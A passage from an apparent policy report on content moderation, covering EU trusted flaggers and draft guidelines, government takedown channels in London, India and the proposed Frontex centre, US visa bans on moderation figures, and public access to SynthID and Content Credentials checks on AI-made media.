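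The fear that trusted flaggers hold unaccountable power has less support so far. They can't order removals, they must report every year, and a regulator can revoke their status. The seven organisations in the study described platforms that ignored them, which does not suggest censorship, though they would be unlikely to describe their own mistakes. The legal scholar Jacob van de Kerkhof has pointed out that people whose posts are removed may never learn that a trusted flagger was involved. Outsiders would also find it hard to use the accountability rules without reliable data on individual notices.

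The view that trusted flagging is symbolic fits the smaller organisations best, because they took on a public task without funding and platforms decide how much of their work gets through. Sekwenz and colleagues worry that politicians will treat a harm as dealt with because the scheme exists, even if no flagger covers that harm. The status is not purely symbolic, though, because interviewees found it useful, and one valued it as a way to bring uncooperative platforms to a regulator's attention. The scheme seems to help already strong organisations most, and to give others mainly a title and more work.

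A public fund could change that balance. Platforms could pay into it, but paying flaggers directly would undermine the independence criterion. If governments paid, some flaggers would depend on the state, as REspect! already does. The money would therefore have to pass through a body that neither platforms nor governments control.

### The draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), published on 29 May 2026, would tell coordinators how to award, suspend and revoke the status, and tell platforms what giving priority to flaggers' notices means in technical and organisational terms. The draft also covers the contents of annual reports. The guidelines would not be binding, but national regulators are likely to follow them, which could reduce the differences between countries that troubled the flaggers at the workshop.

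Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* that the draft would let private companies and rights-holders apply, but would ask regulators to examine commercial applicants more strictly. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, urged coordinators in its *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) to refuse rights-holders altogether, because they profit from quick removals and face few consequences for mistaken ones. It also wanted police forces excluded and warned that the reporting duties would burden small NGOs. Regulators have not followed the advice about rights-holders, but they have so far approved no law enforcement body. The interviews support the warning about small NGOs.

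The German digital industry association BVDW objected to the draft guidelines. Its *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026) argues that Article 22 sets the same criteria for every applicant and that the Commission shouldn't add any for commercial ones. This is a strong legal point, since guidelines can explain a law but can't extend it. But the law does require objectivity, and a regulator can reasonably ask more questions about an applicant's objectivity when it earns money from each removal. The German internet industry association eco broadly welcomed the draft and asked for targeted improvements to make it more practical (*Trusted Flagger*, 2026).

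Civil liberties groups focused on flaggers with links to governments. The Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, welcomed the plan for a public database and the statement that platforms must assess each notice themselves, according to CADE's *The Global Network Initiative calls for tighter safeguards for government-trusted flaggers*. Its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* proposed that flaggers with links to a government should have to reapply every two years and meet minimum standards, such as a certain share of precise and well-supported notices. The same test would make sense for commercial flaggers and would be fairer than judging them by their motives. However, a full application every two years could use up much of the time a small charity has for notices.

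EFF and the free expression group ARTICLE 19 also sent joint comments (York, 2026, *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission on the DSA*). Paragraph 31, which would deny trusted flagger status to authorities that can order removals, has caused the most heated dispute because the Commission has since proposed that the EU border agency Frontex apply for that status.

Guidelines could fix some of the practical problems with little effort. A single form for all platforms, with no limit on links and an automatic receipt, would save flaggers more time than any change to the criteria. Article 44 of the DSA already provides for common technical standards on how flaggers submit notices.

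The consultation closed on 10 July. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines in the second half of 2026, but the text was still a draft on 18 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

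## Governments with privileged reporting channels

Frontex would be the first law enforcement body among the EU's trusted flaggers, but police forces and ministries elsewhere already have direct reporting channels to platforms. They have used them against rappers, journalists and political parties as well as criminals. Whether officials send an order or a request partly determines how much power the channel gives a government and whether anyone can challenge the result.

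### Orders and requests

A removal order binds the platform. A court or legally empowered authority issues it and states which law the content breaks, and a platform that refuses faces a penalty. Under EU rules on terrorist content, for example, national authorities can order a platform to remove a post within one hour. The platform or the uploader can challenge an order in court. Article 9 of the DSA also requires orders to give reasons and explain how to contest them, and the platform normally has to notify the uploader of the order.

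A platform is free to refuse a government request made under the platform's own rules. An officer points out a post, and the platform's staff check it against those rules, which usually forbid more than the law does, so the post may be legal. The platform still has reasons to comply, because police may know of a danger that its staff can't see, and a company has little to gain from a dispute over one video with a government that can regulate it.

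If the platform agrees to remove the post, the uploader may have no official decision to challenge in court, because no authority has issued an order. A lawsuit against the platform would depend on terms of service that give it wide freedom to remove content. The uploader may not even know that the police were involved. Under the DSA, a platform must say whether it acted on a notice, but it has to name the sender only where this is strictly necessary.

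The takedown notices that India's government sends platforms through its Sahyog portal are something between orders and requests, because a platform that refuses one risks losing its legal protection.

| Channel | Who decides on removal | Test | How the uploader can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal order | A court or authority | The law | In court |
| Sahyog notice | The platform, under threat of liability | The law, as an official reads it | In court, if the uploader learns of the notice |
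| Trusted flagger's notice | The platform | The law, though platforms often apply their own rules | Complaint to the platform, outside dispute body or court |
| Police request under platform rules | The platform | The platform's rules | The platform's own appeal, if it allows one |

### Drill music and the Metropolitan Police

In January 2022, London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta and asked it to review everything containing "Secrets Not Safe", a new drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a style of rap that is particularly popular with young Black British people. The police told Meta about gang violence in the city, including murders, and feared that the track would lead to retaliation.

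Meta's specialists decided that a reference to a 2017 shooting was a "veiled threat", which Meta's rules forbid. They removed a clip of the music video from an Instagram account that publicised British music, along with 52 other posts, including the rapper's own. Meta's software later removed the content another 112 times, so one email led to 165 removals in total. The rapper, Chinx (OS), also lost his account.

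The Oversight Board (2022) overturned Meta's decision. It found too little evidence of a credible threat and held that Meta should have given more weight to the track's artistic nature. The board accepted that police can supply context and expertise, but it wanted Meta to judge their requests independently, especially when they concern art by members of minorities. Meta had set no minimum criteria for such requests.

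The board also used freedom of information law to ask the police how many requests they had sent in a year. The police first reported 286 requests and 255 removals. In January 2023 they corrected both numbers, which had been far too low.

| June 2021 to May 2022 | Requests | Removals | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill, all social media and streaming companies | 992 | 879 | 89% |
| Drill, Meta only | 28 | 24 | 86% |
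| All other music | 0 | 0 | – |

The corrected answers appear in the Oversight Board's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2023). The board asked for the policy and criteria behind the requests, and the police force replied that it held no such information. The force said that officers with specialist knowledge helped platforms understand the language and context, and that it wanted platforms to remove harmful content quickly.

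The 89% figure measures how often platforms agreed with the police, and they may have agreed without much checking. The one request the board examined was unjustified, but a single case that Meta chose to refer isn't enough to estimate how many of the other removals were wrong. Some removals may have prevented violence. It is harder to defend the fact that the police made no requests about other music. Officers looking for gang threats might find most of them in drill, but without written criteria nobody outside the force can check whether they looked anywhere else.

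Nearly all the requests went to companies other than Meta. The police have worked directly with YouTube since 2018, and YouTube often removed videos within hours, according to VICE. YouTube told VICE that it worked with the police to understand local context.

Chinx (OS) couldn't have brought the case himself. Meta told the board that users can't appeal to it over decisions made by Meta's specialist teams, which handle every police request that doesn't come through the public reporting tool. DJ Mag's *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever* reports that the rapper heard about the ruling when his manager called to say the BBC wanted an interview.

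Meta's Oversight Board recommended a standard procedure that would require state bodies to say which rule a post breaks and supply evidence. It also asked Meta to publish data on government requests, check the results for bias and let users appeal. These conditions would make the requirements for police requests similar to those the EU's Digital Services Act already sets for trusted flaggers.

### India's Sahyog portal

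Sahyog lets Indian government agencies send takedown notices to platforms through one website. According to The Wire, the home ministry disclosed Sahyog's existence during a Delhi High Court case, after the court noted that police and platforms needed to communicate in real time in urgent cases.

X's legal challenge to the Sahyog portal concerns two sections of the Information Technology Act of 2000. Section 69A lets the central government order platforms to block content on grounds such as national security and public order, under rules that include review by a committee. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but clause (3)(b) withdraws that protection if a platform leaves unlawful content online after the government notifies it. Sahyog notices rely on clause (3)(b). X argues that this clause only sets a condition for legal protection, and that officials who want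 something blocked must use Section 69A and follow its safeguards (Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*).

Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge in September 2025. He wrote that social media could not be left in "a state of anarchic freedom" (quoted in Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*). He also held that X, as an American company, couldn't rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls this reasoning weak, because the constitution's guarantee of equality does apply to foreign companies. Under the ruling, the platform that receives a notice can't invoke the right to free speech, and the Indian user who has that right may never see the notice.

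After the ruling, X called Sahyog a "secretive online portal" that would let millions of police officers issue arbitrary orders. The government soon restricted access, and since November 2025 only senior officials and police officers ranked deputy inspector general or above may send these notices. They must give reasons, and a higher official reviews the notices every month. This addresses the complaint about how many officers could issue orders, but the review takes place inside the government and after the content has been removed.

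X also told the appeal court that it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 removal requests (91%) it received from Indian authorities between January and June 2025, according to BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate* (2025). X cited the figure as proof that it obeys official directions. The count includes requests made outside Sahyog, but it shows that even a company suing over the system rarely refuses a request.

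In February 2026 the government cut the deadline for obeying a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three, and the deadline for acting on individuals' complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two. X's 2025 figures average about 160 government requests a day. At that rate, its staff would have to decide on about 20 requests every three hours, day and night, to meet the new deadline.

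The two-hour limit helps an Indian pupil or teacher who reports a sexual deepfake, since US law gives platforms 48 hours. A reviewer can recognise a nude image in seconds, but deciding whether a post about a minister is unlawful takes longer, and a platform that has three hours and risks losing its legal protection will usually remove the post. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) reported in August 2026 that platforms were increasingly restricting posts by journalists, political parties, activists and media organisations after notices under clause (3)(b), with little transparency or legal recourse.

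The courts haven't yet decided whether the system is lawful. The comedian Kunal Kamra, who is challenging both Sahyog and the rules behind it, complained in July that the government still hadn't answered his petition (Benwal (2026), *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). On 22 July the Supreme Court halted his case and three others, including X's appeal, while it considered the government's request that it hear all four itself. The Bombay High Court then adjourned Kamra's case indefinitely, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The Supreme Court's order left the portal running, so the delay favours the government.

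In a public-interest case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court directed X to join the Sahyog portal. X asked the court in August to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). The case shows how hard it is to build a fast reporting channel only for victims, because once X joins the portal to deal with deepfakes, officials can also use it to complain about other content, such as a cartoon.

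Governments' direct channels to platforms also attract impostors. In the autumn of 2026, X told two Indian digital rights groups, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Software Freedom Law Centre, that the Delhi Police wanted it to act against their accounts and posts. The groups questioned the notices' authenticity in court. X investigated, found that an unidentified impostor had sent them, and promised not to act on them, according to Webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026). It is unclear whether the impostor used Sahyog or another route. The fraud came to light because X had told the groups about the notices, so they could object. Someone whose post was removed without notice within three hours would have had no reason to suspect a forgery.

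### Frontex and paragraph 31

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed an Online Monitoring and Response Centre within Frontex. The centre would watch public social media posts about the EU's external borders and migration, notify platforms of illegal material and apply for trusted flagger status. The Commission says it needs the centre because smuggling networks organise border crossings on social media. According to Euronews' *Planned overhaul of Frontex sparks backlash in Brussels* (2026), the proposal is part of a wider plan to triple Frontex and expand its deportation powers, and the plan has met resistance.

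Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content under Article 9 of the DSA, or to demand information about individual users under Article 10. Jahangir identifies this combination as the centre of the dispute, because the Commission had advised against something very similar five months earlier.

Under paragraph 31 of its draft guidelines, public authorities that can issue Article 9 orders "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". A department of an authority could still qualify if it had enough autonomy and no power to issue orders. The draft's example of good practice is a regulator that turns down a market surveillance authority because platforms couldn't tell whether it was writing to them as an authority or as a trusted flagger. Its example of poor practice is a platform that treats an autonomous department's notices as orders.

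Twenty-eight organisations, including EFF, asked the Commission in November to withdraw the Frontex powers. They argued that platforms would inevitably treat the agency's notices as "proxy takedown orders". They also doubted that national authorities would judge an EU agency's requests independently, and that users would learn what had happened or be able to contest it. Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status*, adds that Frontex has a record of failing to protect people from serious human rights abuses. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, reports that one member of the European Parliament objected that the plan would put online speech "under a border agency's watch".

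The Commission replies that its proposal respects the line between notices and orders, since platforms would still decide for themselves whether to act on each notice. The wording of paragraph 31 gives the Commission some support, because the paragraph concerns bodies that can issue orders, and Frontex could only ask others to do so. But the reason for the paragraph applies to Frontex almost as strongly. A platform that rejects a Frontex notice might receive a national order about the same post the next day, so its staff would soon learn to remove posts when Frontex first flags them.

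Under the proposal, Frontex would monitor content related to disinformation and "hybrid" threats, as well as smuggling and violence at borders. Much disinformation is legal, and Article 22 gives priority only to notices about illegal content, so Frontex would collect many posts that it should not flag. It could also work with authorities outside the EU on responses to what the centre finds.

Frontex doesn't need trusted flagger status to report smugglers' adverts, because it can send ordinary notices like anyone else. Europol, the EU's police agency, has referred terrorist material to platforms since 2015 without being a trusted flagger. The status would give Frontex's notices priority, which the Global Network Initiative's *GNI urges European Commission to strengthen safeguards against government misuse* (2026) describes as "a form of privileged access to content moderation systems". The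 group worries that governments could use it to get content removed without the usual oversight.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal. If it passes unchanged, Frontex would presumably apply in Poland, where it is based, and the Polish regulator would have to choose between the Commission's guidelines and the Commission's plan. The decision could also affect other flaggers, such as the financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal that already have the status for reporting scams, because paragraph 31 would raise the same question about any of them that can order removals.

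### The REspect! dispute

In Germany, the dispute over government influence began with REspect!, which the Bundesnetzagentur approved as the country's first trusted flagger on 1 October 2024. REspect! can report content but cannot order platforms to act. The agency's president, Klaus Müller, announced that platforms could now remove illegal content, hate and fake news very quickly and without bureaucratic hurdles.

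Hateful and false statements are often legal in Germany, so Müller seemed to be promising the removal of lawful opinions. Wolfgang Kubicki, then a vice-president of the Bundestag, was among the politicians who attacked the plan as a threat to free speech. Critics also pointed to the ministries that fund REspect! and to Müller's past as a Green minister in a state government. The agency replied that it had meant only illegal content, that platforms decide what to remove, and that courts make the final decision.

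The agency's correction describes the law accurately. Müller's first version described what critics feared would happen in practice, and the law alone can't prevent that, because a platform may remove a lawful post that a flagger reports. REspect!'s funding is weak evidence of bias without examples of lawful posts that it reported and platforms deleted. A regulator could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing a sample of a flagger's notices, with the names of victims and uploaders removed.

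### The US entry bans

The US government has treated this kind of work as censorship. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that it would restrict visas for foreign officials responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. Most examples in the internal memo behind the policy involved state power, such as threatening to arrest people over posts on American platforms or fining the platforms. By December the State Department was telling consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, or trust and safety.

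On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X about $140 million under the DSA for breaking transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people. On 23 December he barred five people from the United States, accusing them of "organized efforts to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints". The table gives the reasons as the US District Court for the District of Columbia summarised them in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), drawing on the complaint of the researchers who sued.

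| Person | Position | Reason for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European commissioner | A 2024 letter warning Elon Musk of penalties if X didn't curb illegal content |
| Imran Ahmed | Head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Research on hate and disinformation, and campaigns to make advertisers and platforms act on it |
| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index | Its ratings of news sites for disinformation risk |
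| Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Leaders of HateAid | Their work at HateAid, which helps people who face abuse online seek its removal |

Ballon and von Hodenberg called the bans an act of repression and said they would not be intimidated. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, accused Washington of intimidation and coercion.

Breton's letter is the best evidence for the American complaint. He was an official with a say in enforcing the DSA, he wrote to the owner of an American platform, and the Commission said it hadn't agreed to the letter's timing or wording. Platforms also tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so EU pressure can affect what Americans see. The complaint doesn't apply well to HateAid, which can't fine anyone and whose reports platforms often rejected.

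The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include Ahmed's and Melford's organisations, sued in March 2026. According to Poynter (2026), the coalition argued that the policy punished people for their views, and one of its lawyers, Carrie DeCell, disputed that the five had been working for foreign governments. The coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States, and some of its members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public.

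On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by burdening speech and association on the basis of viewpoint. In *visas*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Cushing quote his observation that the December instructions covered "the ordinary work of researchers, fact checkers, platform employees" and others. Such work is very different from the arrests and fines in the original memo.

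The ruling is provisional, and the judge declined to review individual visa denials, so the two HateAid leaders may still be unable to enter the country. He has since partly granted the coalition's request to clarify the order and called for further arguments, according to the Knight Institute, which represents the coalition (*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, 2026).

The bans may also affect who applies for trusted flagger status. HateAid could keep working from Berlin, but a small charity with an American funder, or with staff who have family in the United States, now has another reason not to apply.

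### Censorship claims and removal figures

Approved flaggers could censor people only if they reported lawful posts and platforms removed them relying on the flaggers' judgment. There is little evidence that they report many lawful posts. Most of the organisations on the EU list deal at least partly with fraud, copyright, child protection or other subjects far from political opinion. Outside reviews supported HateAid's lawyers, but HateAid had carefully chosen the posts that were reviewed. Nobody outside seems to have read a random sample of flaggers' notices, as researchers did with copyright notices.

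More figures exist on how often platforms comply, though none of them covers Article 22 notices directly.

| Sender | Period | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Indian authorities, to X | January to June 2025 | 91% |
| Metropolitan Police, about drill music | June 2021 to May 2022 | 89% |
| HateAid, through ordinary report forms | 2024 and 2025 | 44% and 47% |

HateAid and the London police reported different things, and HateAid's notices might do better if platforms gave them priority. But HateAid's lawyers had checked every post it reported for illegality, while the London police had no written policy and often complained about lyrics that broke no law. Platforms seem to defer more to the sender's authority than to the quality of the legal argument.

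Governments' own reporting channels pose a greater risk to lawful speech than trusted flaggers do, and they have weaker safeguards. Trusted flaggers answer to a regulator, whereas the Metropolitan Police released its figures only because the Oversight Board asked for them, and the first figures it gave were wrong.

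## Access to watermark and provenance checks

Anyone who reports a fake may have to convince the platform that AI made it. Hidden watermarks and signed records of a file's origin can provide evidence. Since 7 October 2026, anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can check a file for SynthID, a watermark that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao put in AI-made media. Far fewer people can sign a file in a way that other people's software trusts. Fakes made without the big companies' tools may carry no detectable mark.

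### Hidden signals and signed records

Google DeepMind's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels of an image or video, or to the frequencies in a recording. Because these changes are part of the picture or sound, they can survive a screenshot. But they hold little information, so the person checking learns that a participating company's AI made or edited the file, but not what the AI changed.

Content Credentials hold much more information than watermarks but are easier to lose. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google and Meta. A camera or program attaches a record of where the file came from, which tools edited it and what they changed. It ties the record to the file with a hash and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use reader software to check the signature and compute the hash again.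 If someone altered the file after signing, the hashes don't match and the software shows a warning.

A faker could also create a key and sign a false record. The reader software therefore treats a signature as trusted only if the issuer of the accompanying certificate is on C2PA's approved list, the trust list. Signers can add a timestamp from an approved service to show that the certificate was valid when they signed. The record then still counts after the certificate expires, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard.

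OpenAI uses both methods because each covers a weakness of the other, according to InfoQ (2026).

### One image on its way to a platform

If someone uses ChatGPT to make a fake photograph of an actor hitting a waiter, the file leaves OpenAI's system with a signed provenance record and a SynthID watermark. A screenshot of the image loses the record but probably keeps the watermark. If the screenshot is posted and the watermark has survived, a viewer who uploads it to Google's checker learns that AI made or edited the picture. Heavy compression or further editing might destroy the watermark too.

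Suppose a reporter uses a Google Pixel 10 to photograph a councillor taking a bribe. The phone's camera app attaches Content Credentials to every photo, according to 9to5Google. The photo normally has no SynthID watermark, because Google uses that only for AI output. If a platform keeps the credentials, viewers can see that a camera took the picture. Search Engine Journal reported in May 2026 that Meta would start labelling such photos on Instagram. If a platform strips the credentials, the photo loses its only mark, and the councillor can call it a deepfake. Stripping therefore harms genuine pictures more than AI ones, though the reporter can still show people the original file.

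Provenance records and watermarks can also mislead. A faker could display a deepfake on a good screen and photograph it with a Pixel 10, and the record would correctly show that a camera took the photo. Someone trying to discredit a real photo could ask Google's Gemini to brighten it, then present the watermark Gemini adds as proof that the photo is fake. Google's checker doesn't distinguish between files that AI made and files that it only edited (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). For video and audio, the checker at least shows which segments carry the watermark.

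### Who can check for SynthID

In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a website for checking files. It admitted a few early testers and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list (Google, *SynthID Detector*). The tool worked mainly on Google's own output, so it would have missed a picture made with ChatGPT (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025, *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*).

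| Date | Who could check | What the check covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Early testers, with a waiting list for media professionals and researchers | Google's output |
| Late 2025 | Anyone using the Gemini app | Google's images, then its video |
| May 2026 | Users of Google Search, with Chrome to follow | Google's output |
| October 2026 | Anyone who signs in to SynthID Detector | Output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |

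Giving journalists access first was easier to justify than giving it to celebrities first, as YouTube did with likeness detection, because a journalist who exposes a fake informs many other people. The waiting list mattered less once the Gemini app offered similar checks to everyone. Those checks are limited, though. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives a limit of about ten images, ten videos and ten recordings in 24 hours.

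Constantin reports that by October 2026 Google had watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, and that its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handled more than a million requests a day. The image and video total was about 100 billion in mid-May, which implies about 570 million new ones a day, or roughly 570 for every check. Most people never check, so the watermark will protect them only if platforms look for it.

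The website accepts 20 file formats and reports only whether it detected a watermark. It has daily limits, bans automated bulk checks and keeps a "media signature" of each upload for 24 hours, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google told Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that people can sign in only with one of the three accounts. This excludes people who have none of them and may deter others, such as a teacher who might not want to upload a sexual fake of themselves while signed in to Google under their own name. The pupil shouldn't use the website for such an image, because uploading it could mean sending Google child sexual abuse material.

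In May 2026, Google announced an automated service for organisations that need to check thousands of files and invited them to register for early access. According to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, Google planned to limit the service to trusted partners, partly to avoid showing bad actors how to get around the watermark.

When the detector finds a watermark, that is strong evidence that the image carries one. Google's researchers tested a variant for outside partners on images they had altered to try to defeat it. It found 99.72% of the watermarks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, while the next best method found 83.37% of the watermarks. Rijo notes that these figures come from Google's own tests and that nobody has published accuracy rates for the public website. Some internet users offer tools that they claim can remove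 the watermark, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU).

Google said in May that ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, had also adopted SynthID, but in October the public website's list of four companies didn't include it. If someone used ElevenLabs to fake the teacher's racist insult, the website might not find a watermark in the recording even if there is one.

### Joining the trust list

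Anyone can read Content Credentials, but signing them in a way that others trust requires approval. C2PA's conformance programme has separate lists of approved products, certificate authorities and timestamp services. Any organisation that meets the requirements can join as a certificate authority (C2PA, 2025). A newsroom or camera maker would normally apply to have its signing product approved instead.

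The applicant has to show that its product follows the standard and protects its signing keys, and then complete a legal agreement. Once C2PA approves the product, the applicant can get a certificate from a listed authority. The authority may also require proof from the device's hardware that the product is running as approved. DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, compares the process to product certification. A developer can download free software for making Content Credentials, but the software alone doesn't make the signatures trusted.

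C2PA froze its simpler interim list on 1 January 2026. Certificates on that list work until they expire, and records signed with them remain valid under the old rules. Once their certificates expire, early adopters must go through the new programme to keep their trusted status for future files.

The main cost of getting a signing certificate is probably staff time for engineering, security and legal work. The certificate authority SSL gives certificates away, but organisations must still cover the cost of that work. Its page *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* explains that stricter testing adds costs and can shut out some organisations. SSL has a commercial interest in attracting more signers, but its point is hard to dispute.

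A small local news site doesn't need C2PA's approval if it buys cameras and editing software that are already approved. But if a reporter takes a signed photo and an editor crops it in an unapproved program, the photo's signed record may no longer match the picture. A site that builds its own signing system has to go through the whole approval process, which is easier for a large broadcaster that can assign engineers and lawyers to it. The certificate covers the product, so even an approved system doesn't show that a story is true.

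**Cheap phones.** The programme has two security levels, and the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Google is also adding Content Credentials to video on the Pixel 8 and later models. A witness with a cheaper phone may have no way to sign a recording when making it. If they upload it to YouTube and dispute a likeness claim, they may have to argue that it is authentic, and without a signed original they would need other evidence.

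A provenance record can carry a trusted signature without naming anyone, but its time and camera details could help the police identify someone who filmed them beating a protester. That person might sensibly delete the record before posting, and viewers would then have no more reason to trust the video than any other unmarked file. Platforms can reduce this conflict between anonymity and trust by showing only that a camera made the recording.

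C2PA has a good reason to check signers, because a list that accepted everyone would let forgers sign false records. But in the programme's first phase, applicants vouched for their own compliance, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). The organisers chose this because audits were complicated and they wanted to launch quickly. Self-certification made it easier for small applicants to join, but made the list weaker evidence that a product was secure.

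### Legal duties to offer a checker

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce in a form that software can read, and to make this output detectable as AI-made. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, but an amending law gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a company that breaches the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Cobalt, files that were circulating before August don't need a mark.

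People who publish deepfakes must also label them visibly, and AKOS notes that the extra four months didn't apply to this duty. But the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use of AI, so the labelling duty doesn't cover a classmate who makes a fake of the pupil.

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Google announced on 24 July that it was signing (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Companies that don't sign must show national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

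Signatories generally have to mark content in two ways, with a signed record and a hidden watermark. They must offer a free way to check for both, and the public must be able to use it if the public may see the output. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for checking large numbers of files if the service is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free, unlimited checks. Google's public website doesn't give fact-checkers unlimited checks, so Google has to provide them in some other way.

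The code lets companies restrict text checks to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable. Schools count as experts, so a school could test a pupil's essay even though the pupil has no way to test it. The restriction is supposed to end when better methods become standard.

The signed receipt may be the most useful provision for victims. Anyone who checks a file can ask for one containing the result, the file's hash, the time and the checker's identity. The teacher could attach this to a complaint under the Digital Services Act, and the platform would find it harder to claim that nobody had shown the video to be AI-made. Companies must delete uploaded files immediately after the check, though they may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse.

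California's AI Transparency Act, which became law in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Each must offer a free public tool for checking whether its own system made or altered an image, video or recording. The Act doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only government lawyers, such as the state attorney general, can sue.

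Both laws let each company build a checker for its own output, so a teacher who doesn't know which program made a fake might have to try several websites. Google's shared website reduces this work by covering four companies' output, and the EU code allows others to share a checker too.

The laws differ more on what platforms must do. The EU code only encourages platforms run by its signatories to preserve the records of AI-made content. Under California's 2025 amendment, from 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer buyers in California the option of embedding such data. This could eventually bring signing to cheaper phones, though the amendment doesn't require makers to reach C2PA's highest security level.

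### Whether platforms show the marks

Platforms often failed to label AI content correctly before these duties began. In late 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-made items on large platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and only about 30% received a correct label. The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora that carried Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the footage wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few people would look.

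The Post's test used one video, so it can't show how often each platform fails. Indicator's sample was large enough to rule out chance, but platforms may label the output of some generators better than others, so the 30% may depend on which ones Indicator used. Both tests are about a year old. They measured the labels that viewers saw, and a platform can detect a mark but choose not to show a label.

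Company checkers can also fail. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's tool for identifying images from its Muse Image models missed cropped ones. Cropping is one of the most common edits people make before posting a picture, so a checker that can't handle it is of little use for images from social media.

A new audit could now test separately whether the generator added the marks, whether the platform kept them and whether viewers saw a label. The EU's extension for older systems ended only on 2 December, so no audit could yet show how well companies are meeting the full duty.

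### Files without a mark

A missing watermark doesn't prove that a file wasn't made with AI. The file may come from a model that a faker runs independently, from a company that doesn't use the watermark, or from a time before the company adopted it. Heavy compression may also have made the watermark undetectable, or someone may have removed it. Missing Content Credentials are also inconclusive, since most genuine photographs have never had them.

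People may believe a fake because a checker finds no watermark in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer checks 100 disputed videos, 50 of them fake, and the checker can read a watermark in 20 of the fakes. It finds no watermark in the other 80 videos, 30 of which are fake, so a reviewer who trusted all 80 would be wrong about more than a third of them. The risk is higher when more fakers use tools that don't add watermarks.

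The teacher and the pupil are the most exposed to this problem. An investment scammer may use a well-known video generator, which might leave a mark, but a classmate is more likely to use a nudifier, whose maker has little reason to add one. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. A nudifier company that ignores this ban won't comply with Article 50 either. If a reviewer rejects the pupil's report because the checker found nothing, the pupil is worse off than if no checker existed.

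Missing marks can also hurt people who post genuine recordings. As more phones sign their photos, viewers may start to distrust unsigned ones, which will often come from people with older phones or good reasons to hide. Platforms can limit this harm by treating a detected watermark as evidence that AI was involved and a trusted camera record as evidence that a photo is genuine, while reviewing files with neither as they did before.

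## Access to deepfake detectors

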